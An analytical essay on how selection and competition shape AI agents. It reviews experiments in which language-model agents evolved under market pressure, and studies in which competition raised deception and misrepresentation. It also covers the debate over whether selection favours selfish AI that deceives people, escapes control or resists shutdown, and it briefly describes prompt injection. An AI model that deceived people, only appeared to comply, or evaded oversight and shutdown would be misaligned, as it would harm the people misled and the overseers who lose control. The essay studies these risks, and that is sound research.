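| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | about a work week |

The GPT-5 figure comes from METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, and the Claude figures come from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). Cotra notes that the estimate for Opus 4.6 has a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, partly because METR had few tasks that long. METR has since added longer tasks, so the last row isn't strictly comparable with the others. According to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months, which would make it ten times longer in a year.

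Equal multiples don't always represent equal progress, though. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people from 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

The time horizon measures how difficult a task an AI can complete, rather than how long it works unsupervised. Agents usually finish tasks several times faster than people do. A model's horizon could lengthen because the model makes better decisions at each step, without any selection for agency itself. Agency may then increase because it is correlated with the capability that customers and developers want.

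Agents do worse on work that a computer can't easily check. In tests that Kinniment and colleagues published in November 2026, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But METR rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this kind of task, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

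Epoch AI similarly tried six models on tasks from its own work. As Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, none met the standard that Epoch AI expects of employees. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam 2026) compares data from inside two AI companies with the time horizons that people infer from models' general capability scores. At an 80% success rate, the inferred horizons were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's internal work and 41 times as long as those in Google's. An inferred horizon of ten hours would correspond to about 18 minutes of internal work at OpenAI.

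Agents already seem to make a large difference in one important kind of real work, AI research and development. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before (the plausible range was about 1.3 to 3 times), and METR attributed the acceleration mainly to AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't easily check the estimate. The finding fits both Gwern's claim that agents help to produce better AI and Drexler's account, in which AI automates research as a service.

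### The costs of agency

Even small error rates add up over a long task. If an agent has a 1% chance of a fatal mistake at each step, it will finish a 100-step task only 37% of the time. At 0.1% per step, that rises to about 90%. Agents that notice and correct their mistakes can do better, but a person using a tool has a chance to catch an error at every step.

A 50% success rate is also far too low for many jobs. If an agent that completes half of all 40-hour tasks had the same chance of failing in each hour of work, it would reach 99% reliability only on tasks of about 35 minutes or less. Real failures depend more on the task. GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Customers can therefore get much more from an unreliable agent if they learn which tasks it can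 do.

Adding agents can improve or worsen performance, depending on the task. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (Banu, 2026) discusses tests by Kim and colleagues of 180 arrangements of AI agents. On financial research, which divides easily into separate parts, specialist agents with a coordinator raised the success rate from 34.9% to 63.1%. On planning tasks whose steps depend on one another, teams did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. Teams without a coordinator amplified errors about four times as much as coordinated teams.

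Long tasks can be expensive too, because the model has to account for earlier steps. If each step adds 1,000 tokens and the model rereads everything each time, it processes about 5 million tokens in 100 steps. Developers reduce this cost by storing intermediate results and summarizing the history. Even so, an agent costs more than a search engine for questions that a search engine can answer.

Whether it pays to supervise an agent depends on how much harm its mistakes can do. Suppose an agent makes one serious error in every 1,000 actions, and a person can check an action for $1 and catch 90% of the errors. Checking is worthwhile if the average error costs more than about $1,100. A company might then let the agent send appointment reminders on its own but require approval for bank transfers. If a better agent makes only one error in 10,000 actions, the threshold rises to about $11,000, and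 many actions are no longer worth checking.

The company's threshold may be too high if other people bear part of the cost. Liability rules can correct this by making the company pay for the damage its agents do. Gwern accepts that regulation, or fear of rare disasters, may slow or even stop the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to adopt them to remain. In 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $400 million in under an hour. According to Gwern, no high-speed trading firm could stay profitable with many people approving trades, so staff had little time to step in when something went wrong.

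### Replacement or a wider range?

The least agentic system possible answers a single question and takes no action. Many systems at or near this minimum remain popular, such as the image classifier with the most downloads in Laufer and colleagues' counts. The most agentic systems could therefore become much more agentic while the minimum stays the same, as in a passive trend. The rise in agency among leading models does look driven, since successive releases have completed increasingly long tasks, but this doesn't show that people are giving up simpler systems.

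Agents can increase the demand for tools. An agent that plans a trip may run dozens of searches, check a map and use a classifier to discard irrelevant reviews. An agent is more likely to displace a tool when it does the same job, as when a programmer stops copying suggestions from a chatbot and lets an agent edit the code directly.

Better usage data would help settle how often this happens, but the answer also depends on what we count. Suppose that 95% of requests to an AI company are simple chats of 1,000 tokens and 5% are agent tasks of 100,000 tokens. Agents would then account for 84% of the tokens, so the company's data could support either a report that agents dominate AI use or a report that hardly anyone uses them.

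Tools can lose share to agents without disappearing. If daily chats doubled from 1 billion to 2 billion while daily agent tasks grew from 10 million to 500 million, chats would fall from 99% to 80% of the total. Selection would be favoring agents even though they hadn't replaced any tools.

### Predators, prey and escalation

The paleobiologist Geerat Vermeij argues that competition, especially between predators and prey, has driven living things to acquire and use energy faster. Banu compares this escalation to the shift from chatbots to agents, which use more computation to do more. Banu offers the comparison as "a conceptual lens, not as a tested empirical claim".

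Banu suggests three pressures on AI agents: attacks, users' demand for more complex work, and the need to save tokens and time. Only the attacks closely resemble predation. In a prompt injection, for example, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email, hoping an agent will follow them. Developers improve their defenses, and attackers look for ways around them. Users who ask for harder work aren't trying to defeat the agent, and pressure to save tokens may favor a simpler system.

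To test the analogy, researchers could track whether attacks and defenses improve in response to each other over successive releases. They would also need to check whether agents that face attackers become more agentic than those that don't. An invoice-sorting program that reads only a company's own files faces few attackers, so we have little reason to expect escalation to change it.

Even where the analogy holds, escalation may not favor agency. A clam can respond to stronger crabs by growing a thicker shell, without becoming better at hunting. Similarly, a company can respond to an attack by adopting one defense Banu discusses, which requires a second, independent approval before an agent can act. This makes the agent safer by making it less agentic.

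## What evolves when language-model agents are put under selection?

Experiments can show what would have happened to AI systems without competition, which sales figures and release records can't. Researchers give copies of a language model slightly different instructions, let some copies replace others, and compare the outcome with a population in which copies survive at random. Few studies have tried this so far, and most of them leave out part of the design.

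### A market in arithmetic

The most complete experiment, published by Pilgrim and colleagues in October 2026, is a market of 20 arithmetic agents that differed only in their system prompts. All the agents ran Claude Sonnet 4.6, and in each of 25 rounds all 20 got the same problem, such as (60,494 × 65,125) − (15,306 × 43,936). They had no calculator, and the researchers switched off the model's separate reasoning stage, so any step-by-step working had to appear in the answer.

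Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for every answer, right or wrong. In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units, so an agent had to be right 80% of the time to break even, and three wrong answers in a row would bankrupt a new one. In the other market, wrong answers cost nothing, but each token of output cost 1 unit, so an agent broke even at 100 tokens per answer. At the start, the average agent lost more than 200 units a round in each market.

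The same language model replaced bankrupt agents by rewording the prompts of profitable survivors. Its instructions for rewording them didn't mention arithmetic, prices or bankruptcy. The agents had no memory, got no feedback and never learned how the market paid them, so none could have planned to exploit the rules.

The researchers ran each market ten times, and did the same for the neutral condition, which had no selection.

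| Condition | Accuracy, round 1 | Accuracy, round 25 | Tokens per answer, round 1 | Tokens per answer, round 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors fined | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Tokens charged | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| No selection | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

The prompts show how the populations adapted. When errors cost money, late prompts told agents to work step by step and "Double-check your calculations". When tokens cost money, late prompts contained lines such as "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory".

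The rise to 94% took only about 19 replacements per run (0.74 bankruptcies a round), which is fewer than the number of agents. Much of the improvement therefore probably came from eliminating the worst founding prompts and copying the best, rather than from a long series of small improvements. The token market replaced about 50 agents per run and still hadn't settled. When the experiment ended, its average agent was using 160 tokens per answer and losing 60 units a round, so selection for even shorter answers would presumably have continued.

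### Copying without selection

In the neutral condition, each round replaced two randomly chosen agents with reworded copies of randomly chosen ones. Any consistent change must therefore come from the copying, as in Polyworld's random runs.

Accuracy still rose by 29 points. The test for this rise gave a p-value of 0.039, below the usual threshold of 0.05, but Pilgrim and colleagues ran 12 tests, which made a false alarm more likely. After they corrected for this, the p-value was 0.117. The rewording may have favored accuracy, but we can't be sure.

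There is good reason to suspect that it did. All the prompts descended from a two-sentence prompt, so rewording could easily add text but had little to remove. If longer prompts tend to produce more working, answers would get longer and more accurate on average without any general push in that direction. That would be a passive trend, with the original prompt as the lower bound. Alternatively, the rewording model may tend to write careful, detailed instructions whatever prompt it starts from. That would be a driven trend caused by transmission bias. Researchers could distinguish the two by starting from long prompts and counting how often the copies get shorter.

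The random populations are the right baseline for judging selection. Compared with that baseline, final accuracy was significantly higher in the market that fined errors and significantly lower in the market that charged for tokens, where token use was also significantly lower. The only change the researchers couldn't attribute to selection was the rise in token use in the market that fined errors, since 443 tokens is not significantly more than the baseline of 383.

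Selection probably caused more than half of the 57-point rise in that market. Attributing 29 points to rewording would probably overstate its effect, because the random populations went through about two and a half times as many rewordings, which gave a bias in the rewording more opportunity to affect them.

The baseline also shows how much inequality chance can produce. By round 25, the largest founding lineage in a random population made up 32% of the agents on average, compared with an equal share of 5%. A model family with many descendants, like those in Cebrian's Hugging Face data, may therefore owe some of its success to luck. In the token market, the largest lineage averaged 93% of the agents, and in eight of the ten runs every surviving agent descended from a single founder.

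### Why charging for tokens reduced accuracy

Across the 1,751 agents in the experiment, those that used more tokens tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of 0.82 (1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship). The correlation was between 0.78 and 0.82 in each condition, including the one without selection, so selection didn't create it. It arises because writing out the working uses tokens but prevents mistakes.

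The Price equation shows what follows. Let a be an agent's accuracy and t its token use, and suppose that relative fitness w falls by b for each extra token and depends on nothing else. The selection term for accuracy is then:

Cov(w, a) = −b Cov(t, a)

Accuracy and token use rise together, so Cov(t, a) is positive and selection lowers accuracy as a correlated trait, even though accuracy isn't part of the fitness rule. The price on tokens determines which prompts spread, and which other traits change as a result depends on the language model.

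The link between length and accuracy may not hold elsewhere. With a correlation of 0.82, a straight line accounts for about two-thirds of the variation in accuracy, so some prompts could be both brief and accurate. With a calculator, the agents could have given brief, correct answers, and charging for tokens might have done no harm. Pilgrim and colleagues tested only one model on one kind of problem, and they adjusted the rewording instruction, the population size and the number of rounds in a pilot. They present their setup as one set of conditions sufficient for this kind of evolution, and don't claim that real markets work the same way.

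Other correlations will be harder to foresee. Researchers know that language models do better at arithmetic when they write out their working, but a company that selects its customer-service agents for short calls may not know which other traits it is selecting for.

### Cooperation across generations

Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, studied a game in which success depends on how others behave, unlike the arithmetic market, where agents never dealt with one another. Twelve agents start with 10 units each. In each of 12 rounds they form pairs, one member of each pair chooses what share of its units to give the other, and the game doubles the gift. Every agent finishes with 10 units if nobody gives anything, but the average rises to 30,720 if everyone always gives everything.

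An agent can do better in the short run by keeping what it has, unless others penalize it for this. To let them do so, the game shows each donor how much the recipient last gave, how much the recipient's partner in that exchange had given before it, and so on for up to three steps. After the game, the six richest agents survive. Six newcomers read the survivors' strategies and scores, write their own strategies, and join the next game. A run lasts ten generations.

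The result depended on the language model. Populations of Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more cooperative in three of five runs. In the first generation, agents in those three runs gave away between 50% and 54% of their units on average, compared with 44% and 47% in the other two. Cooperation declined in all five runs with GPT-4o, and in several populations of Gemini 1.5 Flash it rose and then collapsed. When the researchers let donors spend their own units to destroy a recipient's, Claude's populations did better and Gemini's did much worse, because Gemini's agents used this punishment in 14% of encounters.

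Selection may not have caused the increase in cooperation. Newcomers in the Claude populations were often more generous than the survivors whose strategies they had read, while GPT-4o's newcomers were often less generous. A transmission bias would produce this pattern, and Vallinder and Hughes say they would need a further experiment to rule one out. They compared survivors with discarded agents in the best run for each model, which is close to measuring the selection term. Selection favored more generous agents in six generations of the Claude run and two of the GPT-4o run. But the agents knew that the best half would survive, so some of the change could have come from deliberate strategy.

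*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* avoids transmission bias. Three newer models wrote thousands of game strategies as code, half under "collective" instructions that put the group first and half under "selfish" instructions that put the user first. Simulated users then copied the model and instruction of users with higher payoffs. Occasional mutations replaced one instruction with the other at random, which by itself would lead to an even split. The researchers ran each version 100 times and measured welfare on a scale from the worst possible total payoff (0%) to the best (100%).

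| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public good | 40% | 11% | 65% | 4% |
| Preventing a disaster | 18% | 9% | 57% | 23% |
| Shared resource | 56% | 19% | 91% | 15% |

The rules of the public-good game partly explain why group size matters. The game doubles each contribution and divides it equally among the group, so a player who contributes 1 unit gets back 50% of it in a group of 4 but 3% in a group of 64. Small groups also vary more in their makeup, and some consist entirely of cooperators. These cooperators earn more than the selfish players in other groups, so users copy the cooperators.

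The 56% figure is weak evidence that selection favored cooperation, since mutation alone would have produced 50%. In that version, 84% of the users ended up with Gemini, split almost equally between the two instructions, so selection seems to have acted mainly on the choice of model. The simulation also leaves out communication between agents, brand loyalty and the cost of switching, any of which could change the result.

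### Survival and mating

Several simulations from 2026 put agents under pressure to survive, but survival doesn't produce evolution unless the survivors pass something on. Hansen, Tonini and colleagues (2026), in *The Energy Society*, gave five agents a supply of energy that they spent by generating tokens and replenished by answering exam questions. An agent shut down when its energy ran out, and only a donation from another agent could restart it. The cost of generating T tokens with a model of S billion parameters was:

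0.015 × T × √S

Larger models used more energy per token: a thousand tokens took 30 units for a model with 4 billion parameters and 45 for one with 9 billion. When the instructions told agents to maximize their own energy, the three smallest models stayed active for all 30 rounds in every run, while the two larger models used more energy than they gained. This was still true of the larger models when the researchers removed the size penalty.

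As in the arithmetic market, charging for tokens worked against agents that wrote a lot. But the simulation had no reproduction, so it shows which models would have had an advantage rather than what would have evolved. It also included only two larger models, both from Alibaba's Qwen family, so wordiness in those two models could be mistaken for an effect of size. Changing the instructions also changed the agents' behavior without any selection. When Hansen and colleagues told the agents to maximize the group's energy instead, some gave away so much energy to restart others that they shut down themselves.

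Pasichnyk (2026), in *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents*, placed 16 agents on a grid where they could gather food, trade, fight and starve. The agents traded most when they needed a moderate amount of food to survive. They made 11 or 12 trades when each agent needed 2 units of food per turn, 29 when each needed 5, and 8 when each needed 7. Pasichnyk interprets this as a sign that moderate pressure is best for cooperation.

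The data give little support to that reading. At a cost of 7, the game lasted only 20 turns instead of 60, and trades made up a slightly larger share of the agents' actions than at a cost of 5. There was only one run at each cost except the lowest. Two earlier runs at the lowest cost, with an older version of the program, produced 37 and 4 trades, a difference larger than the supposed effect.

In another version, agents could propose to mate and the recipients could refuse. There were no attacks, compared with 76 in a survival game with the same cost of living. However, this was a single run on a smaller grid, with fewer turns and a new option to send messages. Only three offspring were born, and they inherited numerical attributes such as strength and speed, not strategies. The absence of fighting therefore shows how the language model responded to a different game, and we can't infer from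 it what mating pressure would do to a population over many generations.

*TerraLingua* (2026) comes closer to an ecosystem. Its agents have limited lifespans, need food and can reproduce, and the researchers set them no goal. They can also write texts that remain after they die, so later agents inherit ideas as well as whatever their parents pass on. Cooperative norms, division of labor and attempts at government appeared, and some texts branched into families of later versions. But runs diverged depending on which inventions happened to appear, and a language model did much of the interpretation. An ecosystem like this allows more surprising outcomes than an arithmetic market, but their causes are harder to identify.

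### Breeding better programmers

The agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine evolve toward a target that people chose. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) starts with one simple programming agent, made up of a fixed language model and the code that lets it use tools. The system picks a parent from an archive, preferring agents that score well on a programming test and have few offspring. The parent examines its own test results, proposes an improvement and edits a copy of its code. If the new agent can still edit code, it gets a score and joins the archive.

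After 80 rounds of this, the best agent solved 50% of the problems on SWE-bench, a test based on real software repairs, compared with 20% for the original. A separate run on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, raised the score from 14.2% to 30.7%. These gains alone are weak evidence about selection, because the best score in an archive can never fall. Better evidence comes from a comparison run in which the system always modified its latest working version, whatever its score. This largely removed selection on test scores, and the system did worse.

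Some of the tools and working habits that evolved through selection on SWE-bench also helped on another programming test and with a newer language model. The evolved agent scored 28.9% on Polyglot, which played no part in selection, twice the original agent's score. When a newer language model replaced the one used during the run, the evolved code solved 59.5% of SWE-bench problems, compared with 19% for the original code.

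The best agent's lineage didn't improve at every step. Twice, an agent in it scored worse than its parent but later gave rise to better ones, much as harmful mutations sometimes led to complex functions in Avida. An agent's own score can therefore be a poor guide to what its descendants will achieve. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, a 2026 survey, describes a successor called the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides evolution by the productivity of whole clades (an agent and all its descendants).

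This is a breeder scenario, in which capability rises because the breeders made it the condition for having offspring. We can't tell from this experiment whether an open market would also reward capability. Zhang and colleagues found no harmful behavior in the evolved agents, but they warn that selection for test scores alone could introduce security flaws or unwanted behavior that the tests don't detect.

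### Deception without a population

Two other studies report that competition makes language models more deceptive. In both, a single model or agent changed in response to feedback, and there was no population of rivals in which some left more descendants than others. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* classifies training within one model as development, not evolution. In the Price equation, such changes belong in the transmission term.

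El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small open models to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. A model wrote two versions of each item, and 20 simulated readers chose the one they preferred. El and Zou then trained the model on the winning version. In a second method, they also trained it to predict the readers' comments. In the results that follow, a win rate of 50% would mean that readers liked the trained and original models equally.

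| Task | Model | Win rate against the original | Type of deception | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% |
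| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.78% | 5.53% |

Deception increased in five of the six cases, even though the models were instructed to be truthful. But success and deception didn't always increase together. Llama became more popular on social media while spreading less disinformation. With the simpler training method, Qwen's misrepresentation in sales pitches rose from 0.91% to 1.43% while its win rate stayed close to 50%.

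Lying also can't explain most of the gain in sales. Human readers preferred the trained Llama model's pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56%, yet misrepresentation had increased by only about 3 pitches in 1,000. Most of the improvement must have come from something else, such as better writing, unless the automated check missed a great many false claims. (The percentages in the paper's abstract look more dramatic partly because they are relative increases. Some of them also pair a gain from one model or training method with a rise in deception from another.)

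In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) had agents compete for contracts in 50 invented business scenarios. After one session, each agent reflected on the result and rewrote its own instructions. When the instructions neither allowed nor forbade deception, the average win rate across six models rose from about 6% to 37%. The share of sessions with at least one falsehood rose from 88% to 94%, and the share of conversational turns with deception rose from 48% to 63%.

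The agents were therefore lying in most sessions before they had adapted, and much of what they learned may have been how to bid better. After the rewrite, Grok-4 was deceptive in a smaller share of turns than any of the other five, yet it won more often than three of them. Selecting agents by their wins therefore wouldn't necessarily have favored the most deceptive ones.

Ying and colleagues call deception an "evolutionarily stable strategy", meaning that rare alternatives can't displace it once nearly everyone uses it. To show this, they would have had to introduce a few honest agents into a deceptive population and see whether the honest agents spread. They didn't run that test, and their experiment included only one rewrite. The results do give a reason to run it, because agents that had deliberately refined their deception did very well in new scenarios. Those based on Gemini and Qwen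 won in all nine, while the Qwen agent that had tried to become more honest won in two-thirds.

### Small populations and artificial markets

Chance has a large influence in a population of 20. A standard model of this, named after the statistician Patrick Moran, replaces one individual at a time with a copy of another. If a single new variant reproduces r times as fast as the N − 1 others, the probability that its descendants eventually take over is:

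(1 − 1/r) / (1 − 1/r^N)

A variant with no advantage has a 1/N chance of taking over a population of N agents. With 20 agents, that chance is 5%, and a 1% advantage raises it only to 5.5%. With 1,000 agents, the same advantage raises it from 0.1% to 1%. An experiment with 20 agents can therefore detect strong selection, such as that in the token market, but can hardly detect slight advantages that might matter among millions of deployed agents. Small populations also drift in different directions from run to run, so the ten runs per condition in the arithmetic market are much stronger evidence than one run would be.

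A different limitation of an artificial market is that the researchers set the prices. Pilgrim and colleagues charged either for errors or for tokens, but real customers usually care about both. We can estimate what a market that charged for both would favor by comparing the average agent from the end of each market. The accurate agent uses 443 tokens and is wrong 6% of the time, while the terse one uses 160 tokens and is wrong 90% of the time. At 1 unit per token, the accurate agent costs 283 units more per answer but makes 0.84 fewer errors, so it is more profitable if the fine for an error exceeds about 337 units.

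The experiment's 500-unit fine would be enough if customers caught every mistake. If they caught only half, the expected fine would be 250 units per error, and the terse agent would be more profitable again.

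## Does selection favor selfish AI systems?

Selection can favor an AI system that makes more mistakes than its rivals if customers don't notice many of them. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, expects selection to work similarly against honesty and obedience. He thinks companies and armies will adopt whichever agents get the best results, and that these agents will often deceive people, gain power and make themselves hard to switch off.

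### Hendrycks's argument

The argument has four steps:

1. AI development meets the conditions for natural selection.
2. Competition between companies and between countries makes this selection strong, perhaps strong enough to outweigh people's efforts to keep AI safe.
3. Natural selection tends to produce selfish behavior, and the things that sometimes prevent this in nature won't protect humans from AI.
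4. The most successful AI systems will therefore tend to be selfish.

The 2023 paper concludes only that evolutionary forces "could" make the most influential agents selfish. In lecture slides, Hendrycks (2024) drops the "could" and adds that some misalignment is inevitable, meaning that some AI systems will act against what people want.

Hendrycks thinks AI will meet the conditions for selection because there will be many agents and they will differ. Customers want agents for different jobs, and a group of varied models usually makes better decisions than one model alone. He also describes a fictional scenario, which he considers highly improbable, where selection doesn't get started. A careful company called OpenMind discovers a simple algorithm that can learn any task, and prices it so that others have little reason to develop a rival. OpenMind's researchers would then largely decide what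 AI was like.

An appendix gives the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's stricter version of Lewontin's conditions. Under it, a trait is sure to evolve by selection if it helps cause the differences in copying and offspring inherit it without "developmental bias". AI developers deliberately introduce such a bias when they train unwanted behavior out of each new version. A selfish trait could then become rarer even though selection favored it.

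According to Hendrycks, the strength of selection depends on how quickly AI systems change, how many different ones there are and how fiercely their developers compete. He thinks competition has already made AI less safe. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. Later systems learned for themselves and performed better, but even their developers couldn't fully explain how they worked. This history shows developers giving up transparency for performance, but it isn't evidence that the opaque systems behaved more selfishly.

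His main reason for expecting worse behavior is that an agent with fewer scruples has more options. An agent told "don't get caught breaking the law" can do some profitable things that an agent told "don't break the law" can't. Suppose an illegal shortcut saves a company $10,000, and a company that gets caught pays $200,000. An agent that always takes the shortcut saves money overall only if regulators catch it less than 5% of the time. A cleverer agent would estimate the risk each time and break the law only when it expected to save more than it lost in fines. With good estimates, it would do at least as well as a law-abiding agent, as long as nobody avoided it for being untrustworthy. But people do avoid businesses they can't trust, and a bank might well reject an agent that weighs fines against profits, even one that had never broken the law.

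### What does "selfish" mean here?

Hendrycks defines selfish behavior as behavior that helps an agent's own information spread, often at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends this. For example, male lions often kill cubs that other males have fathered, which makes the mothers ready to mate sooner. This behavior can spread without the lions knowing anything about genes.

On this definition, an AI that automates a task and leaves people jobless has often behaved selfishly, even if it has no concept of a human. So has an AI that helps developers build more capable but less understandable systems, because this weakens human oversight. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) defines selfish traits slightly differently, as those that expand AIs' influence at humans' expense. An AI can have influence without propagating. For example, a single system that runs a country's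 power grid has enormous influence but may leave no copies.

Such a broad definition makes it easier to show that selection favors selfishness, but harder to show that the result is dangerous. The mechanical loom would count as selfish because it spread at the expense of hand weavers, yet it posed no risk of deceiving its owners. Hendrycks acknowledges that selfishness doesn't have to involve power-seeking or self-preservation. An agent that hoards resources may leave fewer copies than one that spends them on offspring, and an agent may sacrifice itself to save others like it. To conclude that selfish AI systems would be dangerous, we therefore need a separate reason to think they would spread by deceiving or overpowering people and not simply by doing their jobs cheaply.

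### Why kinship and reciprocity might not help

Animals do help one another, often at some cost to themselves. Much of this help goes to relatives, and biologists explain it with a rule from the biologist W. D. Hamilton. A tendency to help will spread if

rb > c

Here c is the number of offspring the helper gives up, b is the number the recipient gains, and r is relatedness, roughly how much more likely the recipient is to share the helper's heritable traits than a random individual is. In a varied population of AI agents, two copies of the same agent have an r close to 1. An agent that gives up one copy of itself so that its twin can make two will spread their shared traits. Between an AI and a human, r is about zero, so no benefit to the human is large enough to satisfy the rule. Hendrycks misstates the inequality, but his conclusion follows from the correct version. He adds that we are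 much more closely related to cows than to AIs, and that we wouldn't want AIs to treat us as we treat cows.

Unrelated individuals can also cooperate because they expect something in return, either from the partner they help or through a good reputation. Hendrycks thinks this will protect humans only while we have something to offer. AIs far more capable than people may gain as little from cooperating with us as we do from cooperating with ravens. He doesn't expect competition between groups to protect us either, because he thinks groups made up only of AIs would outperform groups that included humans. The AIs in those groups might cooperate very well with each other and treat us as outsiders.

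These arguments concern how useful people would be as partners, but people can also offer AI systems the chance to be run and copied, which doesn't depend on our skill. A good sheepdog is far better than a farmer at rounding up sheep, but the farmer decides which dogs breed, so dogs that please the farmer have more puppies. Similarly, as long as people decide which AI systems to run and copy, selection can favor systems that please people, however little we contribute to the work. Reciprocity would fail when people lost control over copying, which might happen before AI had overtaken us or long after.

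The economist Tyler Cowen raised a similar point in Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* He asked why Hendrycks, who he said put the chance of doom above 80%, had offered only verbal arguments when biology and economics are full of formal models. Cowen wanted a model to include people's tendency to copy and recommend the AIs that please them, at least at first. He doubted that most of us want ruthless assistants any more than ruthless employees. He also wanted the model to include contracts that people can give AIs to reward good results, as employers do with workers they can't watch all day. If the AIs stopped doing useful work altogether, people might stop investing in them.

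Cowen's request was reasonable, because the verbal argument doesn't establish how large any of these effects would be. But a model in which people copy whatever pleases them doesn't guarantee a good outcome, since an AI can please people without helping them. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) is one attempt at a formal model. It penalizes AI systems that people judge to be self-directed, but lets some avoid the penalty by only appearing to comply or by escaping human control.

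### Breeding for docility

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but they think Hendrycks changes the meaning of "natural selection" during his argument. He uses a minimal definition that includes breeding to show that selection applies to AI, but his examples of selection producing selfishness are lions, cuckoos and parasites, which evolved without breeders. Dogs also evolved under selection in the minimal sense, and many breeds became gentle and obedient because people killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding. Some fighting dogs became vicious because their breeders wanted them to be.

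Boudry and Friederich use Godfrey-Smith's idea that a population can be more or less Darwinian. AI is less Darwinian because developers redesign systems suddenly and borrow from rivals, but Boudry and Friederich regard the developers' foresight as the most important difference, especially when it guides which systems people keep.

We can't predict what a process will produce from how Darwinian it is, though, since a careful breeder can select for cruelty and blind selection can produce a harmless moss. Their argument depends on the claim that the people who choose AI systems mostly want docile ones.

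Hendrycks anticipated much of this, arguing that a developer who must keep up with competitors has little real choice, so artificial selection under competition amounts to natural selection. If customers leave whenever an agent refuses to act dishonestly, a company that prefers honest agents may have to abandon them or go out of business. The two sides therefore make different predictions only when competition rewards something that people don't want.

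Boudry and Friederich reply by pointing to two dangerous technologies that have become safer. Airlines compete hard, yet flying is much safer than it used to be, partly because passengers care about safety. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie revealed serious security failures, and the legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power has also become safer, despite early predictions that competition to build cheap reactors would erode standards. Regulators played a large part in both cases.

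Airline customers have a strong reason to choose a safe airline because they would be on board in a crash, but an AI agent may harm people other than its buyer. For example, a company may be pleased with an agent that negotiates its contracts by misleading suppliers. Liability laws could make the company pay, as they did with Pan Am, but only if someone discovers the deception, which may be harder to notice than an air crash.

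Boudry and Friederich mention two further differences. AI has many more uses than a reactor, so regulators can't easily list the ways it might fail, and its inner workings are much harder to understand. They don't think either difference makes selection blind. Farmers bred crops for thousands of years without understanding heredity. Breeding sometimes went wrong, as when a new variety of potato turned out to be poisonous, but farmers were still selecting for what they wanted.

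A clever AI might realize which traits people are selecting for and pretend to have them. Boudry and Friederich find this argument close to circular, because an AI that hides its selfishness must already be selfish. But selection only explains why a trait becomes common after it has appeared. A selfish tendency could arise by accident in training, and if it also led an agent to behave well whenever anyone was watching, selection might spread it. Boudry and Friederich say that this Darwinian process would have to build up over many generations without developers noticing and reversing it, and that nobody has given a good reason to expect this.

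They do agree with Hendrycks about what would happen if AI systems copied themselves and competed for resources without human supervision. They quote Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist who imagined a walled park where millions of robots fight for control of a factory and the winners reproduce. They would expect many generations of this to produce AIs that seek dominance and resist being switched off. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), Boudry complains that discussions of AI risk pay too little attention to evolution. Most writers rely instead on instrumental convergence, the idea that a sufficiently intelligent system will seek power and try to preserve itself because doing so helps with almost any goal. He considers that argument more speculative, whereas selection has produced selfish creatures before.

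### The exchange in PNAS

In *Evolvable AI* (PNAS, April 2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish breeding from uncontrolled evolution, as Boudry and Friederich do, but they find breeding less reassuring. Breeding cows for milk doesn't make them better at escaping, but breeding AI for cognitive ability may, as a side effect, make it better at escaping human control.

In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry points out that decades of selection have made chess programs far stronger than any grandmaster without making them harder to control. He argues that a desire for dominance doesn't come with intelligence, and that either someone has to program it or it has to evolve over thousands of generations of blind selection.

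This is a better reply to claims about AI systems' motives than to claims about whether people can control them. An agent that gets better at finding security holes or persuading people gains new ways to avoid being switched off, whatever its goals, while a chess program that gets better at chess does not, because it can only choose moves. Someone could then use the agent to evade control, or the agent could evade control itself while doing an ordinary task.

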